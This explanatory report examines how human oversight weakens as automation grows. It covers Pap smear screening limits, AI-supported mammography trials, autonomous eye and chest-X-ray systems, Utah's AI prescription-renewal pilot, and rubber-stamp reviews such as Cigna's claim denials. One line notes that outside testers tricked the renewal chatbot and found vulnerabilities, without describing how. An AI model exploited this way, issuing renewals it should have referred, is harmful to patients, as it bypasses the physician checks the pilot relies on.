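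Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Rules under this law let a technologist screen at most 100 slides in no less than eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit for four hours of screening is 50 slides. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each technologist, based on performance, and review it every six months.

The limit of 100 came from expert opinion, as Gutierrez (2016) acknowledges on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Cytology Workload Issues*. Birdsong says that there were no robust data but that laboratories clearly needed some limit. So when a machine could do part of the search, nobody knew what level of accuracy the old limit protected.

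### How the machine divides the work

The FDA approved the first of these machines, the ThinPrep Imaging System, in 2003. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, the manufacturer's guide, describes how it works:

1. The machine scans the slide and picks 22 fields of view (small areas) that seem most likely to contain abnormal cells, based on features such as how dark the cell nuclei are.
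2. A motorised microscope takes the technologist to each field in turn.
3. If all 22 look normal, the technologist may report the slide as negative without looking at the rest.
4. If any field looks abnormal, the technologist must examine the whole slide, which is about 120 fields.

On most slides, then, a person sees less than a fifth of the area. If the machine fails to pick the field with the abnormal cells, the technologist has little chance of finding them.

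The approval trial suggested that this was a good trade. Eight technologists at four laboratories screened 9,550 usable slides by hand and then, 48 days later, with the imager. Three independent pathologists decided the correct diagnosis when the two readings disagreed or both found something abnormal, and they checked a sample of the rest.

| Correct diagnosis | Detected by hand | Detected with the imager | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
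|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline or worse | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) |
| Low-grade lesion or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| High-grade lesion or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Only the gain for borderline or worse results was statistically significant. The trial had only 139 slides with high-grade lesions, the kind most likely to become cancer, which was too few to rule out chance. The change for borderline or worse results also varied by laboratory, from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 14.4. Still, there was no sign of a large loss from skipping most of the slide.

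### Where the limit of 200 came from

The FDA also doubled the daily limit, on much weaker evidence. It didn't have to change the 100-slide rule, because the CLIA rules require laboratories with automated devices to follow the manufacturer's instructions (Gagnon 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*). The FDA-approved ThinPrep label allowed up to 200 slides a day. The FocalPoint GS, a rival system that picks ten fields, got a limit of 170 in 2008.

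*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) describes how the FDA calculated a daily workload. The trials recorded how many slides each technologist screened and for how long. The FDA excluded days of less than four hours and data from technologists whose accuracy fell. It then multiplied an hourly rate near the top of the range by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

The fastest technologist in the ThinPrep trial averaged 230 slides a day on this basis, but actually screened around 120 a day, in about 4.2 hours. Extrapolating from a half-day's work to a full day is risky when people detect less the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). Faison defends the method for setting an upper limit, but not for deciding how much people should do every day.

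Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, calculates that a full day at the limit, 200 slides in eight hours, allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide and using the laboratory's computer takes 91 of those seconds, which leaves 53 for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

In the trial, faster laboratories showed no sign of doing worse. The fastest, at a projected 204 slides a day, improved its detection of borderline or worse results by 13.6 points, and the slowest, at 109, improved by 14.4. But this comparison covers only four laboratories, and the technologists at the fastest averaged four and a half hours of screening a day.

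### Inconsistent counting and the correction of 2010

The label set a maximum number of slides but gave little guidance on how to count them. Laboratories could count a slide once whether the technologist looked at only 22 fields or went on to examine the whole slide, although the second takes more than four times as long by the FDA's estimate. According to Faison, this way of counting is valid only if technologists fully examine at most 22% of slides, the share in the trial.

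Inspectors disagreed too. Those from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the limits, counted slides differently from those from the College of American Pathologists. One pathologist who inspected laboratories told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff screening too many slides. When he found the excess with a calculator, it came "as a complete surprise to them".

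In July 2010 the FDA, working with CMS, issued a correction, *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, that applies to both systems:

- a full examination alone counts as 1 slide
- a review of the machine's fields alone counts as 0.5
- a review of the fields followed by a full examination counts as 1.5

The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. Suppose a technologist clears 120 slides on the fields alone and fully examines another 30 after seeing something abnormal. The total is 120 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5 = 105, which is over the limit. The old method would have counted 150 slides, below its limit of 200. To comply now, the technologist would have to drop ten of the 120 slides cleared on the fields alone.

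Faison explains that the FDA based the weights on a full examination taking 4.8 minutes, as the CLIA limit implies. In an eight-hour day of 200 slides with 22% fully examined, the 44 full examinations take 211 minutes. That leaves 269 minutes for 200 sets of fields, or about 1.35 minutes each. Reviewing the fields alone therefore counts as 0.28 of a full examination, and doing both counts as 1.28. The FDA rounded these weights up to 0.5 and 1.5 to make them simpler and safer.

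If technologists fully examine a share *r* of their slides, the new maximum is:

slides per day = 100/(0.5 + *r*)

| Share of slides fully examined | Old ThinPrep limit | Slides that fit into 8 hours, by the FDA's timings | Limit since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 262 | 166 |
| 22% (as in the trial) | 200 | 200 | 138 |
| 30% | 200 | 172 | 125 |
| 50% | 200 | 128 | 100 |

The correction therefore tightened the limit by about 30% for a laboratory like those in the trial. But the limit still depends on the 4.8 minutes, which came from expert opinion. It also lets a less suspicious technologist screen more slides. Someone who fully examines 5% of slides may screen 181 a day, while someone who fully examines 25% may screen 133. The weights reflect the extra work fairly, but they give a laboratory in a hurry a reason to prefer the less suspicious technologist.

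The FDA also warned that the maximum should "never be used as an expectation for daily productivity". Paxton reports rumours, passed on by the pathologist Ann Moriarty, that in the early days of the imager managers were telling staff they couldn't go home until they had done their 200 slides. Moriarty did not know of anyone who worked that way. There is better evidence that the personal limits had become a formality. The inspector with the calculator estimated that laboratories set the limit at the legal maximum for 95 to 99% of technologists.

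### Detection at a faster pace

A weight of 0.5 reflects how long a review takes, not how well people do it. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested how well three technologists in Indianapolis screened slides as they sped up over eight weeks. The technologists first worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally about 15% faster than that. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

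| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides fully examined | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

Although the researchers had told them there was no quota, the technologists set their own, and two used a timer. They stopped glancing outside the 22 fields, even though their laboratory encouraged such glances, and ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. At times they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three said they could not keep up the pace routinely.

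The numbers are less solid than these accounts. The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, could be chance (P = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues get a significant result by tripling the misses, reasoning that rescreening finds only about 30% of them, but tripling a count adds no evidence. The 8.3% figure also doesn't match the paper's counts. In the fastest phase, the three technologists' abnormal slides add up to 267 out of 3,107, or 8.6%, while the combined table lists 300, or 9.7%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% is unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 9.7% easily could be.

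It is also unclear how dangerous the lost findings were. Most of the fall was in borderline results. At the usual pace, 89 borderline results tested positive for high-risk HPV, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer, and at the fastest pace 102 did. Both were about 3% of all slides. So the technologists may mostly have stopped reporting borderline cells without the virus, which seldom lead to cancer. Elsheikh and colleagues put more weight on the misses that rescreening found, which included high-grade lesions.

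A second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with three technologists and the FocalPoint system. According to Elsheikh's 2012 presentation, the pace rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share of slides fully examined fell from 38% to 19%, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The share of low-grade or worse lesions that technologists missed rose from 1% to 6.9%. This rise is more worrying than the Indianapolis result because the measure excludes borderline cells. But Elsheikh took part in both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

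Renshaw and colleagues compared earlier studies of the ThinPrep imager, counting every slide as one. Elsheikh (2015) summarises the pattern:

- below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy
- from 60 to 103, technologists consistently found more high-grade lesions with the imager than by hand
- above 103, this advantage disappeared

That comparison is between laboratories, which differ in more than speed, but its result agrees with both experiments. The imager seems to improve detection if people use it to look more carefully, and a laboratory can lose that gain by making them work faster.

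The experiments involved only six technologists over six to eight weeks. Elsheikh and colleagues also suggest that the Indianapolis technologists may have been less careful because they knew someone would recheck every slide, much as two pilots may each leave some of the checking to the other.

Even so, the pace they tested was legal. Under the 2010 weights, a day of 118 slides with a fifth of them fully examined counts as about 83 slides, and the limit for the 6.7 hours a day that the technologists screened is about 84. If detection did fall, oversight weakened even though the technologists stayed just within the corrected rule's limit.

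The studies show what happens if laboratories screen as many slides as the rules allow, but not how many laboratories do so. In 2012, Elsheikh presented a survey of 31 laboratories. Every hospital laboratory averaged fewer than 100 slides per technologist per day, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. But few large commercial laboratories took part, and the pressure to screen more slides is probably greatest there.

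### Should the limit be lower?

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended that a laboratory's technologists average no more than 70 slides a day by the 2010 count and fully examine at least 15% of slides or twice the share that turn out abnormal, whichever is higher. This minimum closes the loophole that rewards technologists for finding fewer slides suspicious. The other main professional societies endorsed the proposals, but Hologic's instructions still give an upper limit of 100. The two limits conflict less than they seem to, because 70 is a laboratory average and 100 is the maximum for one person on one day.

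Birdsong gave two further reasons for caution. Women now go longer between Pap smears, so a lesion that a technologist misses has more time to grow. HPV vaccination will also make abnormal cells rarer, so people may get worse at spotting them.

By 2016 the FDA was considering a different approach. Gutierrez described a study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that timed 102 technologists. He proposed giving each technologist individual weights, which the imaging system would update from their recent work. This would fit the limit to the person, as CLIA intended. But weights based only on time would reward rushing, because a technologist who hurried for a few weeks would then be allowed to screen more slides.

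Hologic's next machine, the Integrated Imager, which the FDA approved in 2018, got stricter weights. They were based on a study in which three technologists screened for full eight-hour days, over three days in each of two working arrangements. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* for the device counts a review of the fields as 0.65 of a slide if the machine has scanned the slides in advance, and 0.85 if the technologist waits about 90 seconds for each scan. At 0.65, a technologist can clear at most 153 slides a day on the fields alone, instead of 200.

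### Slides that nobody looks at

An older device, the AutoPap system, went further than any of these. The FDA approved it as a primary screener in 1998, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. It could classify up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review, and the laboratory could file those slides without anyone looking at them. It also had to pick at least 15% for a second human examination, and laboratories could not use it on slides from women they considered high-risk. A copy of the FDA record on the website beudamed lists these terms.

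An FDA advisory panel had rejected the idea in 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company returned with data from about 31,500 slides. *Oncology News International* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with practice at the time.

An invented example shows how this can happen even though the system removes some human review. Suppose 700 of a laboratory's 10,000 slides are abnormal and technologists miss a quarter of them. The machine files 2,500 slides without human review, including 20 abnormal ones, and the laboratory loses the 15 that technologists would have caught. Technologists also miss about 170 of the other 680 abnormal slides. If the second look at the most suspicious slides finds 15 more of those missed slides than an ordinary recheck would, the laboratory detects as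 many abnormal slides as it would have without the machine.

AutoPap moved human attention from the slides least likely to be abnormal to those most likely to be. It is hard to tell whether this worked in practice, because there is no good public record of how many laboratories filed slides unseen or what later happened to the women whose slides they were. The imaging systems that followed require a person to look at some part of every slide.

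### Choosing cells with AI

In January 2024, the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which uses a neural network. The system photographs the whole slide and shows the technologist a gallery of 30 images of cells, with up to 30 more on request. The technologist must look through the whole gallery and can zoom in on any other part of the slide. In a study of 1,994 slides, readers using Genius detected 81.5% of high-grade lesions or worse, compared with 74.0% by hand, but raised slightly more false alarms, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024).

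Hologic tells customers in *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System* that an AI-guided review counts as 0.5 of a slide, which again allows up to 200 a day. This time, reviewers may be able to work that fast. Murphy and colleagues found that reviews took 70 seconds with Genius and 138 with the older imager, and agreed with the final diagnosis about as often with both. At 200 a day, a reviewer has 144 seconds per case, including computer work and breaks.

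Laboratories are short of staff, so they will want to use the time saved. IBMS, the British professional body for biomedical scientists, cites a model in which Genius would save England's screening programme 71,309 staff hours a year, or 69% of the time it spends reviewing and reporting slides. Before laboratories turn those hours into higher daily workloads, somebody should repeat the Indianapolis experiment using Genius, with more technologists and over a longer period.

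### New York's proposed increase

States can set stricter limits than CLIA, and New York limits technologists to 80 Pap smear slides a day. A laboratory director may raise this to 96 for an individual with a good record, but must notify the state each time. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) to raise the limit to 100, the federal maximum, and delete the procedure for exceptions.

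The proposal gives no reason for the new limit, so automation may not be the cause, and the limit would also apply to slides that people screen entirely by hand. Directors would still have to set a personal limit for each technologist and review it every six months, or every three months during a technologist's first year with an imaging device. But under the present rule, a technologist needs a documented record of accuracy to screen more than 80 slides a day. If New York's directors set nearly everyone at the maximum, as the inspector's estimate suggests, most technologists could screen 20 more slides a day without having shown they can do it safely.

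## Replacing human readers of medical images

Breast screening programmes must decide how many people should check each image, a choice related to the Pap smear limits on how many slides one person may check. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, but many countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging*.

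In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most scans show nothing suspicious, so the second reader usually confirms a normal result. If software scores each scan for cancer risk, a screening programme can use a second reader only for the few that score highest.

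### Sweden's randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this arrangement in the Swedish national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, Transpara software scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

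*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening found nothing and before the next one was due (or within two years).

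| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 (14.6 per 1,000) | 765 (14.5 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The drop in readings doesn't show exactly how much time the radiologists saved, because they may have spent longer on a scan when they knew nobody else would read it.

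### Why interval cancers matter most

When a reader misses a cancer, nobody knows at the time, because a woman with a normal result gets no further tests. The mistake comes to light only if she or her doctor later finds a tumour, which is called an interval cancer if it is diagnosed before her next screening. Some interval cancers are not readers' mistakes, because the tumour grew quickly and was not visible on the scan. But if single readers missed more cancers than pairs of readers, the interval cancer rate should rise.

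The detection rate is a less reliable measure of benefit because screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. That is encouraging, but a small invasive tumour can also be slow-growing.

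The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. At the upper limit, the AI group would have about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women than the other group.

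Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This gives a sensitivity of 80.5% (338/420) with AI and 73.8% (262/355) without it. Most of the gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped those women. Others might never have caused symptoms. Results from the next screening round would help separate these cases, because cancers that the AI group's radiologists found early should not appear as new cases in that round.

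MASAI is strong evidence that relaxing a duty to watch doesn't always do harm. About nine in ten women had one reader instead of two, and the results were at least as good. The trial can't show whether the remaining readers became less careful, though, because it also gave them a machine that pointed to suspicious areas. If they did look less carefully, the machine's help could have more than made up for it.

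The share of cancers that only one reader would check also depends on the software version. In a Norwegian study of past mammograms, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% would have had only one reader. With a newer version, that share fell to 6.5%.

This improvement makes the reader's job harder. If screening can find six cancers per 1,000 women and nine in ten scans score below 10, a reader would meet a cancer about once in every 1,200 low-scoring scans with the older version and once in every 2,300 with the newer one. People are bad at spotting signals that rare, as the vigilance experiments showed.

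### Routine use in Germany

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan in this study, known as PRAIM, so it did not relax the duty to watch. Each radiologist could choose for each scan whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara.

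The software labels the scans it rates least suspicious as normal. If a radiologist judges a scan normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 when at least one reader used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, a rise of 17.6%. Radiologists recalled about the same share of women in both groups. These results are less conclusive than MASAI's because the radiologists decided which scans to read with AI. More than half of the rise came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The rise in invasive cancers was 7.8% and could be due to chance. The published results do not cover interval cancers, and some of the researchers work for Vara.

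PRAIM still gives some evidence of how radiologists treat scans that a machine has called normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading these scans and 30 seconds reading scans with no label. Some of that difference is expected because clear scans take less time to read. The researchers also could not measure reading times without AI.

The software also classified the scans in the control group but did not show the radiologists the result. So it is possible to compare scans that it considered normal, with and without the label on display:

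| Scans the AI classified as normal | At least one reader used the AI | Neither reader used the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers confirmed | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists who could see the label were just as willing as the control group to question these scans, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. But they found only 20 cancers in them, little more than half the 36 or so they would have found at the control group's rate. With so few cases, chance could explain the gap, and so could the radiologists' choice of which scans to read with AI. The gap is a reason to test for an effect of the label in a randomised trial, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

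The software showed 2,233 alerts after a radiologist had passed a scan, and the radiologists rejected just over half of them. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the software labelled normal, which were 57% of the total. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. But the programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans, and it could not have noticed if the software started labelling more cancers as normal.

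### Eye and chest images that no specialist reads

Some systems already work without requiring a clinician to interpret the images. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The specialist's examination after a positive result is the only remaining human check, so nobody reviews negative results.

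*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy to test the system. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease, missing about one case in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It doesn't look for other eye diseases that a specialist might notice.

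But many people with diabetes never see a specialist. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to either an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or an ordinary referral. Everyone in the first group had the examination, compared with 22% in the second. Even a perfect specialist who examined only 22% of patients would leave 78% of those with the disease undetected, far more than a system that examines everyone and misses one in eight. The argument for AI screening is weaker where most patients already see a specialist.

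ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It issues a final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. This removes the radiologist's duty to read the normal films, although product certification doesn't override national rules on who may report an X-ray.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested autonomous reporting software on past chest X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. Radiologists had identified 72% of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports, though they don't necessarily report every minor abnormality.

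The software achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reading. It would also have signed off ten abnormal X-rays as normal, about one in 13 of those that no radiologist would have seen. As with Pap smears, the saving depends on how many images can safely go unread, so it would be larger at a clinic with healthier patients.

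### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the same approach on a decision that involves no medical image. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Patients prove their identity, upload a picture of the label and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The chatbot may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

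State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state will not enforce that rule against the chatbot's renewals. It also gives up enforcement against physicians merely for lending their name to a renewal that relies on the AI. The agreement relaxes the human check in three phases:

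1. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. Physicians then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next step. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Pharmacists can refer any AI renewal back to a physician, but the office designed the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so pharmacists do not replace the missing physician.

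In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. They argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

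Doctronic's proposal has a better reply, which is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects every time may be more thorough than the care it replaces. To find out, the pilot would need to measure how carefully physicians usually check renewals.

The first five months of results appeared in May:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician.
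- Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information for the rest.
- At least one of two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.
- Physicians considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 97% is generous because a second physician looked at the renewals the first had questioned, while a mistake the first physician overlooked would still count as agreement. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they would find it hard to notice a question the AI should have asked.

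The state told the medical board that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Disagreement among physicians is a sensible benchmark, but Doctronic's signed agreement has no pass mark. Legion Health's pilot, also in Utah, must exceed 98% agreement in its first phase and 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic would have failed the first-phase test with either 91% or 97%.

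About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found some vulnerabilities.

A clean record would be only weak evidence that the next phases are safe. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same rule of thumb as for the Level 3 cars. The sampling in the third phase can show whether the system is getting worse, but it protects few of the patients in the meantime. If the chatbot handled 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 was dangerous, a 10% sample would include a dangerous one about every five months, and by then nine other dangerous renewals would have gone unreviewed.

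The system may also change between phases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic makes the chatbot less cautious, agreement rates for the older version will no longer show whether physicians can safely stop checking.

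In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's initial term ran to October 2026, and the state had to decide before it expired whether to extend it. The published results therefore show how well the AI agrees with physicians who are reviewing its work, and don't cover renewals made without that review.

### Looser federal review of clinical software

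The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell the news agency whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts see it as a medical device, which the federal government regulates.

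The FDA has also loosened its rules for some clinical software. Since 2016, federal law has exempted from medical device regulation certain programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance did not extend this exemption to software that gives a single specific recommendation. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and it now generally won't enforce device requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. Programs that analyse medical images are still regulated as devices, so the change does not affect mammography AI.

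This relaxes the FDA's review of the software but leaves the clinician's duty to check it unchanged. The clinician's check becomes more important, because for some programs no regulator will have tested the advice beforehand. Such checking is a lot to expect of people who tend to follow wrong suggestions, as the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did.

Congress has gone less far than Utah. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs only if both the state and the FDA had authorised it, whereas Utah's agreement does not require federal approval.

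### What the first years can't show

The main objection to relying on trials such as MASAI is that they measure radiologists when the arrangement is new. The radiologists had learned their job under double reading, knew they were in a trial and worked with the AI for at most 20 months. The interval cancer results, published in 2026, concern scans that radiologists read in 2021 and 2022. The extra years of follow-up tracked what happened to the women, so they don't show how the radiologists behaved later.

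A radiologist who has read low-scoring scans alone for ten years, and almost never found a cancer in one, may come to trust the score. The radiologist's skill could also fade, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. Neither trial result rules out these effects. They are a reason to keep measuring how single readers perform, but no evidence yet shows that single readers get worse.

Supporters can reply that screening programmes are unusually well placed to notice a decline, since cancer registries record the tumours that readers missed. Even so, a single region could need several years to detect one. Suppose a region screens 50,000 women a year and normally has 88 interval cancers among them. Chance alone would move that number between about 70 and 106. A rise of 20% would bring it to 106, which could not be distinguished from chance using one year's figures. Over four years the expected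 total would be 352, give or take 37, and a rise of 20% would add 70, more than chance would usually explain. Allowing two years for interval cancers to appear, the region would have this evidence about six years after the first scans. A country that pooled its data could detect the rise much sooner.

Registries can do this only if somebody has to link their records to the scans, and the requirements vary:

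| Where | What the rules require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| US mammography clinics | An audit of outcomes at least once a year, and a review of earlier scans when the clinic learns that a patient has cancer | A search for cancers that the clinic hasn't heard about |
| Medical devices in the EU | Monitoring by the manufacturer after the product goes on sale | A specific duty to measure whether single readers miss more cancers |
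| Utah's prescription pilots | Monthly reports by the company, and audits by the state | Physician review of most renewals in the last phase |

Monitoring also has to cover the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that British screening services ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect care. The scans differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI. If a programme had used the original setting to decide which scans needed a second reader, it might have sent too many or too few for a second reading.

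Programmes could detect changes in their readers' performance sooner by mixing old scans into the daily work, choosing ones that contain a known cancer but have a low AI score. If single readers caught 80% of these in the first year and 60% in the fifth, the programme would know that their attention or skill had declined, without waiting for women to fall ill. The readers would have to know that such tests occur, which might keep them more alert.

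## Human review that exists mainly on paper: content moderation and automated decisions

When a physician in Utah's pilot approves a chatbot's prescription renewal, the record doesn't show whether they studied the patient's answers or just clicked a button. A nominal review is a human check that satisfies a rule on paper but has little chance of changing the outcome. Four questions help to identify one:

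- Does the reviewer have enough time to consider the case?
- Can they see the information they would need to spot a mistake?
- Do they have the authority to overrule the machine?
- How often do they actually overrule it?

A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority can't correct much, however conscientious they are. The overrule rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the machine as well as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer correctly overrules nine decisions in 1,000. That is 90% of the machine's mistakes if it made ten, but only 4.5% if it made 200. To find out how many it made, somebody has to re-examine a random sample thoroughly or slip in cases with known errors to see how many the reviewer catches.

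### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica obtained internal documents about how the insurer Cigna reviews some routine claims. A system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list, and a company doctor signs a denial if it isn't.

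Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one described doing 50 in ten seconds.

In its published reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching that involves no AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it processes, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the check happens after treatment. It also says that the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a denied claim. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the system lets its doctors reject claims without examining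 them, but declined to give details.

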